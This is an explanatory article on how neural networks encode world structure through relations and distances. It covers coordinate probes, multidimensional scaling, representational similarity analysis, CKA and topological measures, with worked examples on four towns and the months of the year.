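# Relational and distance-preserving encodings of world structure in neural networks

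## Encoding relations instead of positions

A relational encoding in a neural network is a set of internal vectors whose arrangement matches the relations between things in the world, such as which are close together and which are far apart. The arrangement can match well without specifying the position of any single thing. For example, the vectors for Lyon and Geneva might be closer together than the vectors for Lyon and Lisbon, although no number in the network represents Lyon's latitude. Researchers who ask whether a network has learned a model of the world, and not just surface regularities in its training data, have often looked for encoded positions such as latitude. Testing whether the distances between vectors match distances in the world is a different measurement and can give a different result.

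### Activations, embeddings and probes

Most of these networks are transformer language models, which take in text and output a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The model first looks up each token in a table that holds one row of numbers, or vector, per token. This vector is the token's embedding. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes it as the starting state for everything the model computes afterwards. Each layer in a stack then computes something from the vectors of the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to a shared memory because layers add to it without erasing it.

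An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. In Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, it has 4,096 to 8,192 entries, depending on the model's size. It is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so any two activations have a distance and an angle between them. Researchers also use "embedding" more loosely, for any vector that represents a word, an entity or a text, whether it comes from the lookup table or a later layer.

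A linear probe is about the simplest way to find out what a network's activations encode, since no one can tell by looking at thousands of numbers. Researchers collect activations for many inputs whose property is already known, then fit a linear function that predicts the property from the activation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the idea for classification, to measure how well a linear boundary separates the classes at each layer. When the property is a number, the probe is a regression.

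The coordinate probe is the standard example. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and saved the activation at the last token of each name, layer by layer. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true latitudes and longitudes as the rows of a two-column matrix $Y$. Ridge regression then picks the weights

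$$\hat W=\arg\min_W \|Y-AW\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights per coordinate could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training places. For a place outside the training set with activation $a$, the predicted position is $a\hat W$. Experimenters score these predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true coordinates that they account for (about 0.91 for the largest Llama-2). This method is still the usual starting point. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with it, then uses a small nonlinear network to catch location information that a linear function would miss.

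Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the experimenter trains the probe separately, after the network is finished. A good score therefore shows that the information is present in the activations, but not whether the network's output depends on it. He also reviews reasons to distrust raw scores. Probes can extract a fair amount even from networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training items. One check is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe, and see how much the score drops.

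### Four towns and a table of distances

A coordinate probe tests whether a set of activations encodes where each item is. This presupposes a frame of reference, such as an equator, a prime meridian and a unit. An experimenter can also test whether the activations encode how far apart the items are, which requires only a distance matrix listing the distance between every pair. Only this second test makes sense for words in a sentence or animals in a taxonomy, which have no latitude but do have distances, such as the number of steps between them along a tree. Two systems that share no frame can also be compared by correlating their distance matrices, which is the idea behind representational similarity analysis.

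How much of a map can you reconstruct from a distance matrix? Four towns, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, are at the corners of a rectangle 3 km by 4 km, so towns at opposite corners are 5 km apart.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Birch | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Cedar | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Elm | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Someone who has only this table can draw the rectangle, by a procedure called classical multidimensional scaling. *Functional Multidimensional Scaling* (2025) traces it to Young and Householder in 1938, while Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues (2015), in *Euclidean Distance Matrices*, credit Torgerson with introducing multidimensional scaling as such in 1952, for psychologists who had ratings of dissimilarity and wanted a picture. The core of the procedure is one formula,

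$$B=-\tfrac12\,J D^2 J,\qquad J=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

Here $D^2$ is the table with each entry squared (not a matrix product), $n$ is the number of items, and multiplying by $J$ on both sides subtracts the row means and the column means. This works because $\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\|x_i\|^2+\|x_j\|^2-2\,x_i\cdot x_j$. Subtracting the means removes the two squared lengths, and the factor $-\tfrac12$ cancels the $-2$, which leaves the dot product of the two positions, measured from the centre of the group.

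For the four towns every row of $D^2$ contains 0, 9, 16 and 25, with mean 12.5, so each entry of $B$ is just $(12.5-d^2)/2$:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}6.25&-1.75&-6.25&1.75\\-1.75&6.25&1.75&-6.25\\-6.25&1.75&6.25&-1.75\\1.75&-6.25&-1.75&6.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 16, 9, 0 and 0. Only two are nonzero, so the towns fit on a flat plane. The eigenvector for 16 is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and the one for 9 is $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Multiplying each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, 4 and 3 respectively, gives the towns' coordinates, with Alder at $(-2,-1.5)$, Birch at $(2,-1.5)$, Cedar at $(2,1.5)$ and Elm at $(-2,1.5)$. Cedar is 4 km across and 3 km up from Alder, which gives the 5 km diagonal.

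The procedure also works on real tables, where the distances are inexact. Dokmanić and his co-authors applied it to train times between five Swiss cities (158 minutes from Geneva to Zürich, 34 from Neuchâtel to Bern). These times only roughly track distance, because trains run at different speeds and tracks bend around lakes, so the smaller eigenvalues are no longer zero. The procedure keeps the largest two and drops the rest. After rotation and scaling, the resulting layout closely matches the actual map of Switzerland.

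### What distances leave open

That last bit of turning is unavoidable. Move every town by the same shift $b$, and turn or mirror the whole map with an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (one for which $Q^\top Q=I$). The shift cancels in every difference, and

$$\|(Qx_i+b)-(Qx_j+b)\|^2=(x_i-x_j)^\top Q^\top Q\,(x_i-x_j)=\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

The original map, any rotation of it and its mirror image all have the same distance matrix. In the example, the long side of the rectangle landed on the horizontal axis because its eigenvalue, 16, is larger than the other, 9. If the road from Alder to Birch runs north, the reconstruction is a quarter turn off, and the distances can't be used to detect the error. The signs of the eigenvectors are also arbitrary, so the map may come out mirrored. Even with a thousand towns, which have 499,500 pairwise distances and only 2,000 coordinates, the distances don't determine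 the map's position, rotation or handedness.

The solution is to add anchors, which are items whose true positions are known. Two towns with known positions fix a flat map except for a possible reflection across the line through them, and a third known town off that line determines whether the map is reflected.

The labels in $Y$ give a coordinate probe its anchors. Suppose a network represents each town by two numbers, $h_1=7-\text{north}$ and $h_2=2+\text{east}$, which is the true map after a quarter turn and a shift. With Alder as the origin, Alder's activation is $(7,2)$, Birch's is $(7,6)$ and Elm's is $(4,2)$. Fitting a linear probe with a constant term to these three towns gives $\text{east}=h_2-2$ and $\text{north}=7-h_1$. From Cedar's activation, $(4,6)$, the probe correctly predicts 4 km east and 3 km north. Its score is perfect, but its quarter turn and the constants 2 and 7 came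 from the labels. A probe can therefore be highly accurate even if the network encodes only relations. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld whole countries from probe training, the probe put places in those countries in roughly the right relative positions but the wrong absolute ones, which hints at this effect.

A network can also encode position in vectors whose distances from one another mostly reflect something else. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied a transformer trained only on random taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a string of turns such as "N NW NE". They extracted a vector for each of 4,516 intersections and found that these vectors encode the borough's spatial layout. However, how close two vectors are depends mostly on which moves are legal at the two intersections, and less on how near the intersections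 are on the street map. When intersections are grouped by their legal moves, 91% of the vectors align better with their own group's average than with any other group's. A street map reconstructed from the distances between vectors would therefore probably be inaccurate, even though a probe can recover position from the vectors.

### Why training on sequences favours relations

Language-model training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Any internal arrangement that yields the same probabilities does equally well. Suppose the next step in the network multiplies an activation $h$ by a weight matrix $M$. If we rotate all activations, so that $h$ becomes $Qh$, and replace $M$ by $MQ^\top$, the result is still $MQ^\top Qh=Mh$. Linear steps like this one therefore don't make training favor one orientation over another. Steps that act on each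 number in the activation separately do break this symmetry, so single neurons can track location.

Retraining experiments support this. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues repeatedly trained the same autoencoder from scratch on handwritten digits. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. When it compresses each image to two numbers, the results can be plotted. Each run put the digits in different positions, but the distances between them stayed approximately the same. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes such runs as finding similar relations in incompatible coordinate systems. The same holds for fastText and Word2Vec, two published sets of word embeddings trained on different data. Moschella and colleagues compared the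 two vectors for each of about 20,000 words by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.01, but it rose to 0.86 when they described each word by its similarities to 300 reference words present in both sets.

The training text pushes in the same direction, according to Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from how often two words occur near each other, and assume that for places (or dates) this depends only on the distance between them:

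$$P_{ij}=P_i\,P_j\,\tilde C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_j)\big),$$

where $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the overall frequencies of the two words and $\tilde C$ is some function of distance. Turn the map upside down and every $P_{ij}$ stays the same, so a learner that draws only on these frequencies has nothing from which to recover north. For the 48 contiguous US states, a model built on this assumption gave spatial patterns that agree well with those in word embeddings and in the activations of a language model.

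Such a learner produces something much like classical multidimensional scaling, but from a different table. Word-embedding models, on the analysis that Karkada and colleagues use, learn the leading eigenvectors of a normalised co-occurrence table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. Suppose the normalised co-occurrence of two of the four towns is $e^{-d/5}$, which is 1 for a town with itself and 0.55, 0.45 and 0.37 at 3, 4 and 5 km. With enough dimensions, the learned vectors have these values as their dot products, which puts them 0.95, 1.05 and 1.12 apart. The distances keep their order but not their 3 : 4 : 5 proportions, which matters a good deal for what one can claim about a network. The shape is also no longer flat, because the vectors have a third component, besides east–west and north–south, that raises Alder and Cedar and lowers the other two towns. A coordinate probe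 would still succeed, because the two map directions are intact. Karkada and colleagues prove a more general version of this, so one should expect readable coordinates even when the data contain only relations.

There is independent evidence that word statistics contain much of the geographic information. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) fitted coordinate probes to static word embeddings, which give each word one vector regardless of context. The probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 on the Gurnee and Tegmark places. The transformers did considerably better, so co-occurrence in this crude form gives a lower bound.

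The symmetry is an idealisation, because training data often indicates absolute direction or position. The taxi model received compass directions as input. In ordinary text, people write "north of", encyclopedias print coordinates, and writers mention snow more often when describing places nearer the poles. A language model trained on such text therefore has some reason to learn that Oslo lies at about 60 degrees north, but it can store that fact about Oslo without organising its whole internal space by latitude.

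Researchers have tested networks for distance-preserving encodings, or something close to them, in eight settings: cities; years and months; the words of a sentence, where distance means steps through its syntax tree; categories in a taxonomy; the nodes of a graph shown to the network only one edge at a time; items in an ordering learned from neighbouring pairs; analogies, where the relation is a displacement from one item to another; and the embedding spaces of separate models, which researchers can try to match using only the distances within each space. In each setting, the questions are which relations the geometry preserves, how precisely it does so, and whether the network's output depends on them. The answers determine whether an arrangement of vectors counts as a map when no probe can read coordinates from it.

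## Comparing two patterns of distance

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the internal representation of a square need not be square, but should have more in common with the representation of a rectangle than with that of a green flash. Their test requires at least three items, because it checks whether the representation of one item is closer to that of a second than to that of a third.

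Shepard and Chipman's idea is known as second-order isomorphism. A first-order isomorphism would be a resemblance between a thing and its own representation, which, as *Renewing the respect for similarity* points out, only postpones the problem of making sense of the thing. A second-order isomorphism holds between two sets of relations. Let $d(i,j)$ be the distance between things $i$ and $j$ in the world, $h_i$ the vector a network has for thing $i$, and $\delta$ a distance between vectors. The match is exact if there is a strictly increasing function $g$ such that, for every pair,

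$$\delta(h_i,h_j)=g\big(d(i,j)\big).$$

If $g$ only multiplies by a constant, the vectors form a scale copy. But $g$ may also be nonlinear. For example, the four towns' vectors learned from co-occurrence satisfy the definition exactly with $g(d)=\sqrt{2-2e^{-d/5}}$. Whether the definition holds depends on which items and which two distances are chosen. No trained network satisfies it perfectly, so in practice researchers measure how close it comes.

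### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists developed the standard way to compare two patterns of distance. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody knew which unit of a model corresponded to which recording channel. Comparing distance matrices over the same items avoids this problem because matching rows and columns represent the same items in both matrices. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) applied the method to networks that turn sentences into vectors.

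1. Choose $n$ items and record a vector for each.
2. Choose a distance. Euclidean distance is $\|a-b\|$. Cosine distance is $1-\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\|b\|}$, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. Correlation distance is the cosine distance after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries.
3. Compute the distance for every pair, which gives the distance matrix. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe it as a summary of which distinctions a representation emphasises. The second matrix can come from another network, a brain, people's similarity judgments, or a road atlas.
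4. Take the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal of each matrix (those below only repeat them) and correlate the two lists.
5. Run a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the correlation.

The correlation used in the fourth step determines what counts as a match. Pearson's correlation is 1 only if one list is a straight-line function of the other. A rank correlation such as Spearman's is 1 whenever the two lists have the same rank order, so it tests for a second-order isomorphism with any $g$.

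A network might represent the same four towns with the vectors Alder $(0,0)$, Birch $(0,8)$, Cedar $(-8,8)$ and Elm $(-6,0)$. This is the true map doubled in size and rotated a quarter turn, except that Cedar should be at $(-6,8)$.

| Pair | World (km) | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Alder–Birch | 4 | 8.00 |
| Alder–Cedar | 5 | 11.31 |
| Alder–Elm | 3 | 6.00 |
| Birch–Cedar | 3 | 8.00 |
| Birch–Elm | 5 | 10.00 |
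| Cedar–Elm | 4 | 8.25 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.89 and the Spearman correlation is 0.91. Both correlations are below 1 only because of Cedar, since the doubling and the quarter turn do not lower either one.

### Why six distances are not six observations

Misplacing one town changed three of the six distances. Similarly, 100 items give 4,950 distances, but these come from only 100 vectors, and an error in any one vector affects 99 distances. A textbook significance test that treats the distances as independent ignores this, and would count a correlation of 0.03 as significant. Van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, make the same point about brain data, where all distances from one item depend on the same measurements of that item. In the simple case where the items are equally far apart and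 every vector entry has independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, the errors in two squared distances have a correlation of 1/4 if the pairs share an item and 0 if they don't.

The Mantel test, a permutation test, deals with this by shuffling items rather than individual distances. It reassigns the item labels in one matrix, so that rows and columns move together, and recomputes the correlation. After many shuffles, the p-value is the share of labelings, including the original, whose correlation is at least as high as the original's. Each shuffled matrix still contains the distances among the same points, so its entries keep the same dependence. Shuffling the entries individually would destroy that dependence, and Luke Chang warns in a course notebook that this can make p-values too small.

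Four towns can be labeled in 24 ways. Because a rectangle is symmetrical, these labelings produce only six different matrices, four times each, with correlations of ±0.89, ±0.62 and ±0.27. The true labeling and three others tie for the highest score, so $p=4/24\approx0.17$, and even a flawless copy of the map could not get a lower p-value. Chang considers the test too conservative for small samples and calls the best approach an open question. Ten items with no symmetry have 3.6 million labelings, so experimenters try a few thousand at random. The test checks only whether the two matrices are unrelated. With several hundred items, a very weak correlation may pass it, so the size of the correlation matters at least as much as the p-value.

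### Centered kernel alignment

Machine-learning papers often report centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks in 2019. It compares dot products where RSA compares distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two systems' vectors for the same $n$ items, one per row, after subtracting each column's mean. Then $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ contain the dot products between items, and the linear version of CKA is

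$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The matrix $K$ is the same as the matrix $B$ in classical multidimensional scaling, so it contains exactly the information in the squared Euclidean distances. Like RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA is unaffected by rotations, shifts and overall scale.

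For the towns and their distorted copy, CKA is $1481/(18.36\times 82.61)=0.98$, against 0.89 for RSA. Unrelated patterns don't score zero on CKA, because its sums include the diagonal, which compares each item with itself, and it doesn't subtract the average entry. The higher value therefore doesn't indicate a better match. Over the 24 labelings of the towns, CKA averages 0.63 and never falls below 0.30, while the RSA correlation averages 0. A raw CKA value is hard to interpret without a shuffled baseline, at least when there are few items.

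RSA and linear CKA are otherwise closely related. One can correct RSA for the dependence between pairs by estimating the covariance of the errors in the distances and using it to "whiten" both lists of distances, or transform them so that the errors become uncorrelated. According to van den Bosch and colleagues, if the noise is independent and equal across items, the cosine similarity of two whitened lists of squared distances equals linear CKA.

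### Confounded items

Two systems that work differently can have highly correlated similarity matrices because of the items chosen for the comparison. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, using two artificial systems whose workings they knew. They placed birds, dogs, aeroplanes and bicycles on a plane with two made-up features. In one system the similarity of two items depended on the straight-line distance between them, $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, and in the other only on the angle, $\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\|y\|}$. The first system maps the plane into infinitely many dimensions, and the second maps it onto a circle. For a set of birds and bicycles, the two similarity matrices were highly correlated, because items that were far apart also lay in different directions. For dogs and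 aeroplanes, the same two systems gave a low correlation, because distance and direction no longer matched in this way.

They mainly challenge the inference from similar geometry to similar mechanism, as when researchers conclude from a high score that an image classifier sees as the visual cortex does. Researchers can use RSA without making this inference. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) separates the question of how two structures compare from the question of what shows that a system represents a feature. If one of the matrices is a table of distances in kilometres, the comparison involves only one system, so there is no second mechanism to be wrong about.

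The confound remains because French cities are close together and also share a language, so the distances in a network that grouped cities by language alone would correlate with the kilometre table. One can build a distance matrix for language too and test whether kilometres explain anything beyond it. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that such corrections are enough when nobody knows what all the confounds are. In a later paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (2024), they recommend manipulating the images in ways that theory suggests. For cities, this would mean choosing ones for which language and distance predict different positions. Strasbourg is much closer to Stuttgart than to Paris, so a network organised by distance should place it nearer Stuttgart, while one organised by language should place it nearer Paris.

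The similarity of two networks' geometries also doesn't establish whether they compute the same function. In a network with only linear layers, adjusting the next layer's weights can cancel any invertible transformation of the activations, not just a rotation. Stretching the activations in some directions can therefore change the distances between them without changing any output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed networks of this kind and found that RSA correlations fluctuated unpredictably as the weights drifted, even between networks computing the same function. The correlations were stable only under constraints that force a unique similarity matrix. Different constraints led to different matrices, so even then networks computing identical functions could have imperfect correlations. Trained language models aren't linear, and training may well favour some solutions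 over others, but a low correlation is weak evidence that two networks compute different things.

### Strong features and weak ones

The same stretching can hide a relation that a network encodes. Suppose a network has a perfect map of the four towns, except that north–south differences are ten times too large. A linear coordinate probe still recovers every position exactly. But pairs of towns that are 4, 3 and 5 km apart are 4, 30 and 30.3 apart on the network's map, and the correlation with the true distances falls from 1 to 0.01. The Manhattan taxi network may be a naturally occurring example, in which the exaggerated feature is which moves are legal.

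*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) tested this on small networks, each trained on two tasks. RSA should give the highest scores to pairs of networks trained on the same two tasks, and the next highest to pairs with one task in common. The paper found that the scores can be misleading when some features influence the representations more than others. Euclidean distance is sensitive to variance, and a feature's share of the variance depends partly on how complex it is and when the network learned it.

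A partial remedy is to let the strengths vary. Squared Euclidean distances add across perpendicular directions, so one can model them as

$$\delta_{ij}^2=w_1^2\,d_{1,ij}^2+w_2^2\,d_{2,ij}^2,$$

with one distance table per feature and weights fitted to the data. For the stretched map, this recovers the factor of ten and a perfect fit. Van den Bosch and colleagues insist on testing such a fitted model on data that played no part in the fitting, since extra freedom always improves the fit to the original data. It also weakens the claim. A match after reweighting shows that the relation is recoverable from the vectors, while a match without it shows that the relation shapes their raw distances.

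### Which distance?

If a network stores an exact copy of the map, with Alder at $(1,1)$, Birch at $(5,1)$, Cedar at $(5,4)$ and Elm at $(1,4)$, the RSA correlation is 1 with Euclidean distance but 0.37 with cosine distance. Cosine distance makes Alder and Cedar, which are 5 km apart, the closest pair, because it depends on angles at the origin, and from there the two towns lie in nearly the same direction. Subtracting the average vector before computing cosine distance raises the correlation to above 0.99. Van den Bosch and colleagues point out a related weakness of correlation distance. Two vectors of pure noise are about 1 apart, however small their entries, so items that hardly activate the system can look very different.

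All of these distances are also measured in straight lines through the space. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that this is often the wrong comparison. A network can encode a flat sheet of inputs as a plane or roll it up like a Swiss roll. Distances along the sheet are the same in both, but CKA gives a large difference. They instead compare how two networks stretch very small steps in the input. The matrix $G=J^\top J$ describes this stretching at each input, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the hidden activations with respect to the input. They score the difference between two networks as $1-\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}/\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ratios of one network's $G$ to the other's along any direction, and average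 over inputs. The score is 0 if the two matrices differ only by a scale factor at every input. This method distinguished two training regimes that are known to produce different computations but that common measures rated as highly similar. It requires inputs that vary smoothly, so it doesn't directly apply to a list of city names. Other researchers transform the distances so that the comparison depends mainly on neighbourhoods, as in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024).

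No distance measure is correct for every purpose, but having a choice is a problem mainly when researchers choose after seeing the scores. They can usually choose a measure based on their hypothesis. Euclidean distance directly tests the claim that a network's vectors form a scale map. Cosine distance is a reasonable choice if a later layer normalises the length of every vector. When reasonable measures give different results, the difference is a finding about the geometry.

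### Better distances and wider inferences

Noise makes distances too large. If each of the $p$ entries of two vectors has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared distance is the true squared distance plus $2p\sigma^2$. With 4,096 entries and a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds about 82 to the squared distance. True distances of 3 and 5 would come out as roughly 9.5 and 10.3, which preserves their order but not their ratio. If some items are noisier than others, even the order can change.

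The remedy is cross-validation. Measure both items twice and multiply the two differences,

$$\hat d^{\,2}=(a_1-b_1)\cdot(a_2-b_2),$$

where the subscripts are independent measurements. The noise in one difference is unrelated to the noise in the other, so on average their product adds nothing. Some estimates come out negative, and van den Bosch and colleagues advise keeping them, since replacing them with zeros would bring back the bias. Their toolbox also offers a version, called crossnobis, that gives less weight to noisy or redundant entries. A language model in its usual form computes the same activation every time it reads the same text, so it has no measurement noise in this sense. But its activation for "Lyon" varies with the surrounding sentence, and an experimenter who wants the distance between cities, not sentences, can treat different sentences as the repeated measurements.

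To compare the matrices, van den Bosch and colleagues recommend a whitened measure if the hypothesis predicts the relative sizes of distances, and a rank correlation if it predicts only their order. For rank correlation, they prefer a variant called $\rho_a$ to Spearman's, because Spearman's favours hypotheses that predict many ties. This matters for relations such as the number of steps between points on a tree, where distances are whole numbers and ties are common.

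A correlation from one network and one list of items supports conclusions only about that network and that list. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* extends the conclusions to new brains and new stimuli by treating the measured ones as random samples from larger populations. Bootstrap methods do this by drawing new samples from the data, with repeats, and recomputing the score to see how much it varies. For artificial networks, the counterpart of a new brain would be a network retrained from a different random start. Retraining a large language model is far too expensive for most researchers, so they can usually generalise more safely to new cities or words than to new models.

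## What a geometry can preserve, and when coordinate probes fail

A second-order isomorphism requires only that distances among activations be an increasing function of distances in the world, so both a scale copy and a badly warped copy qualify. It also excludes some arrangements that preserve useful information, such as which items are neighbours. A finer grading has three levels. Let $d_{ij}$ be the distance between items $i$ and $j$ in the world, and $\delta_{ij}$ the distance between their activations.

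- Metric preservation: there is one constant $c>0$ such that $\delta_{ij}=c\,d_{ij}$ for every pair.
- Ordinal preservation: $\delta_{ij}<\delta_{kl}$ exactly when $d_{ij}<d_{kl}$, for any two pairs.
- Topological preservation: the correspondence is continuous in both directions, so it may bend and stretch the world but not tear it or glue parts together. For a finite list of items, the practical version is that each item keeps its nearest neighbours and the whole has the same number of separate pieces and loops.

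An exact metric match is also an ordinal one, and an exact ordinal match keeps all neighbours.

### The months as a ring, an oval and a line

The months of the year illustrate each grade. Suppose the distance between two months is the number of steps between them the shorter way round, from 1 to 6, and a network's vectors for the months are equally spaced in calendar order on a circle of radius 1. The match is metric for distances along the circle, since every step is 0.52 long. In a straight line, January is 0.52 from February, 1.41 from April and 2 from July. These straight-line distances preserve the order but change the proportions from 1 : 3 : 6 to 1 : 2.7 : 3.9.

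Stretching the circle to twice its length along the line from January to July leaves each month's two nearest neighbours the same, but April is now closer to October (2.0) than to January (2.24), so the order of distances is not preserved. Cutting the ring between December and January and laying it out straight puts those two months at opposite ends, which changes the topology too.

| Arrangement | Stress | Correlation | Rank correlation | Triplets | Neighbours | Loop |
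|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, along the curve | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Ring, straight lines | 0.13 | 0.97 | 1 | 100% | 100% | yes |
| Oval, straight lines | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 87% | 100% | yes |
| Line | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 82% | 92% | no |

Stress and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation test for a metric match. Stress is the relative error that remains after choosing the best scale factor:

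$$\text{stress}=\min_c\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(\delta_{ij}-c\,d_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}\delta_{ij}^2}}.$$

It is stricter than correlation, which is unaffected by adding a constant to every distance. For example, suppose three towns on a straight road are 1, 1 and 2 km apart. Adding 1 km to each distance gives 2, 2 and 3 km, which are the sides of a triangle, but the new distances still correlate perfectly with the old ones.

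Rank correlation and triplet agreement test for an ordinal match. *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms* (2019) defines a triplet comparison as a statement that item $i$ is closer to item $j$ than to item $k$. The months give 600 such comparisons, excluding ties, and triplet agreement is the share that also holds among the activations. The line's score of 82% is less impressive than it looks, because chance is 50%.

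Neighbour overlap is the average share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that stay the same, here with $k=2$. The line scores 92% because only December and January each lose one of their two neighbours. A single cut barely changes the average, so a different test is needed to check whether a ring has closed.

### Loops and topological RSA

Persistent homology tests whether an arrangement of points has holes. It joins any two points within a distance $r$ of each other, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and tracks the pieces and holes as $r$ increases. For the round ring, the twelve months link into a loop at $r=0.52$, and the loop fills in at $r=1.73$, when months four steps apart join. Between these values there is one piece with one hole. The straight line never has a hole. Features that last over a wide range of $r$ count as real, while short-lived ones are usually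 noise. The sequence in which pairs join depends only on the order of the distances, so two arrangements with the same order of distances go through the same sequence of pieces and holes.

A representation's topology can be right for one notion of the world and wrong for another. Gardner and colleagues recorded about 150 grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced places, in a rat walking around a flat square. They found that the activity had one piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity, which matches a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Sansford, Whiteley and Rubin-Delanchy (2025), in *How high is 'high'?*, then compared shortest paths through the activity with three measures of distance on the floor. The best linear fit came from a distance that wraps around a rhombus-shaped tile, so that a path leaving at one edge re-enters at the opposite edge. They call this a geometrically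 faithful representation of the real world, but it is faithful only to one repeating tile. Places exactly one tile apart should produce nearly the same activity, and no coordinate probe on these cells alone could distinguish them.

Researchers can also build topology into RSA. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, pass every entry of a distance matrix through

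$$GT_{l,u}(\delta)=\begin{cases}0 & \delta\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{\delta-l}{u-l} & l<\delta<u\\[4pt] 1 & \delta\ge u.\end{cases}$$

Distances below the lower threshold $l$ count as zero, and distances above the upper threshold $u$ all count as equally large. If $l$ is zero and $u$ is the largest distance, the result is ordinary RSA. Moving the thresholds close together preserves little more than which items are neighbours. One can also treat the result as a network and replace each distance with the length of the shortest path between the two items.

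Their illustration is a flat figure of eight, sampled at 40 points, next to a near-copy whose strands pass close to each other without touching. The two distance matrices are almost the same, though the figure of eight has two holes and the near-copy has one. The shortest-path lengths differ for many pairs of points, because a path can take a shortcut between strands only where they cross.

On real data the benefit was modest. Lin and Kriegeskorte used brain scans of 24 people viewing 62 images to identify which of eight visual regions a distance matrix came from. Settings that emphasised topology did about as well as settings that emphasised geometry. They also trained a nine-layer image classifier ten times and tried to identify its layers. The two kinds of setting again did about equally well at low noise, but those emphasising geometry did better at high noise. They don't recommend replacing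 ordinary RSA. Their method is most useful for a hypothesis that predicts only a shape, such as "the months form a ring", because many different distance matrices fit such a hypothesis. But it can't distinguish a ring with the months bunched together in summer from an evenly spaced one, because both have the same topology.

### When order alone fixes the map

When there are only a few items, the order of their distances constrains the layout very little. A rectangle 1 km by 10 km has the same order as the 3 by 4 rectangle of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Elm, with the short sides first, then the long sides, then the diagonals. The constraint becomes much tighter as the number of items grows. *The Analysis of Proximities* (Shepard, 1962) described a computer program for reconstructing a layout from data related to the distances by an unknown monotonic function. *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*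 (Kleindessner and Luxburg, 2014) proved a conjecture from the 1960s that the full order determines a large set of points up to scale, shift, rotation and reflection.

*Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding* (Arias-Castro, 2015) considers points that fill a bounded, connected, open region of $d$-dimensional space ever more densely. It proves that any $d$-dimensional layout that preserves the order of their distances comes arbitrarily close to a scale copy of the original, at least away from awkward boundaries. If every pair of distances can be compared, the error shrinks in proportion to the largest gap between the points. Triplet comparisons are also enough to recover the layout, but Arias-Castro could not establish the same rate for them.

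*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) sketches the argument for points that fill a ball. A map that preserves the order of distances must be continuous and send midpoints to midpoints, which makes it affine. It also keeps equal distances equal, so it can't stretch one direction more than another, and the result is a scale copy of the original.

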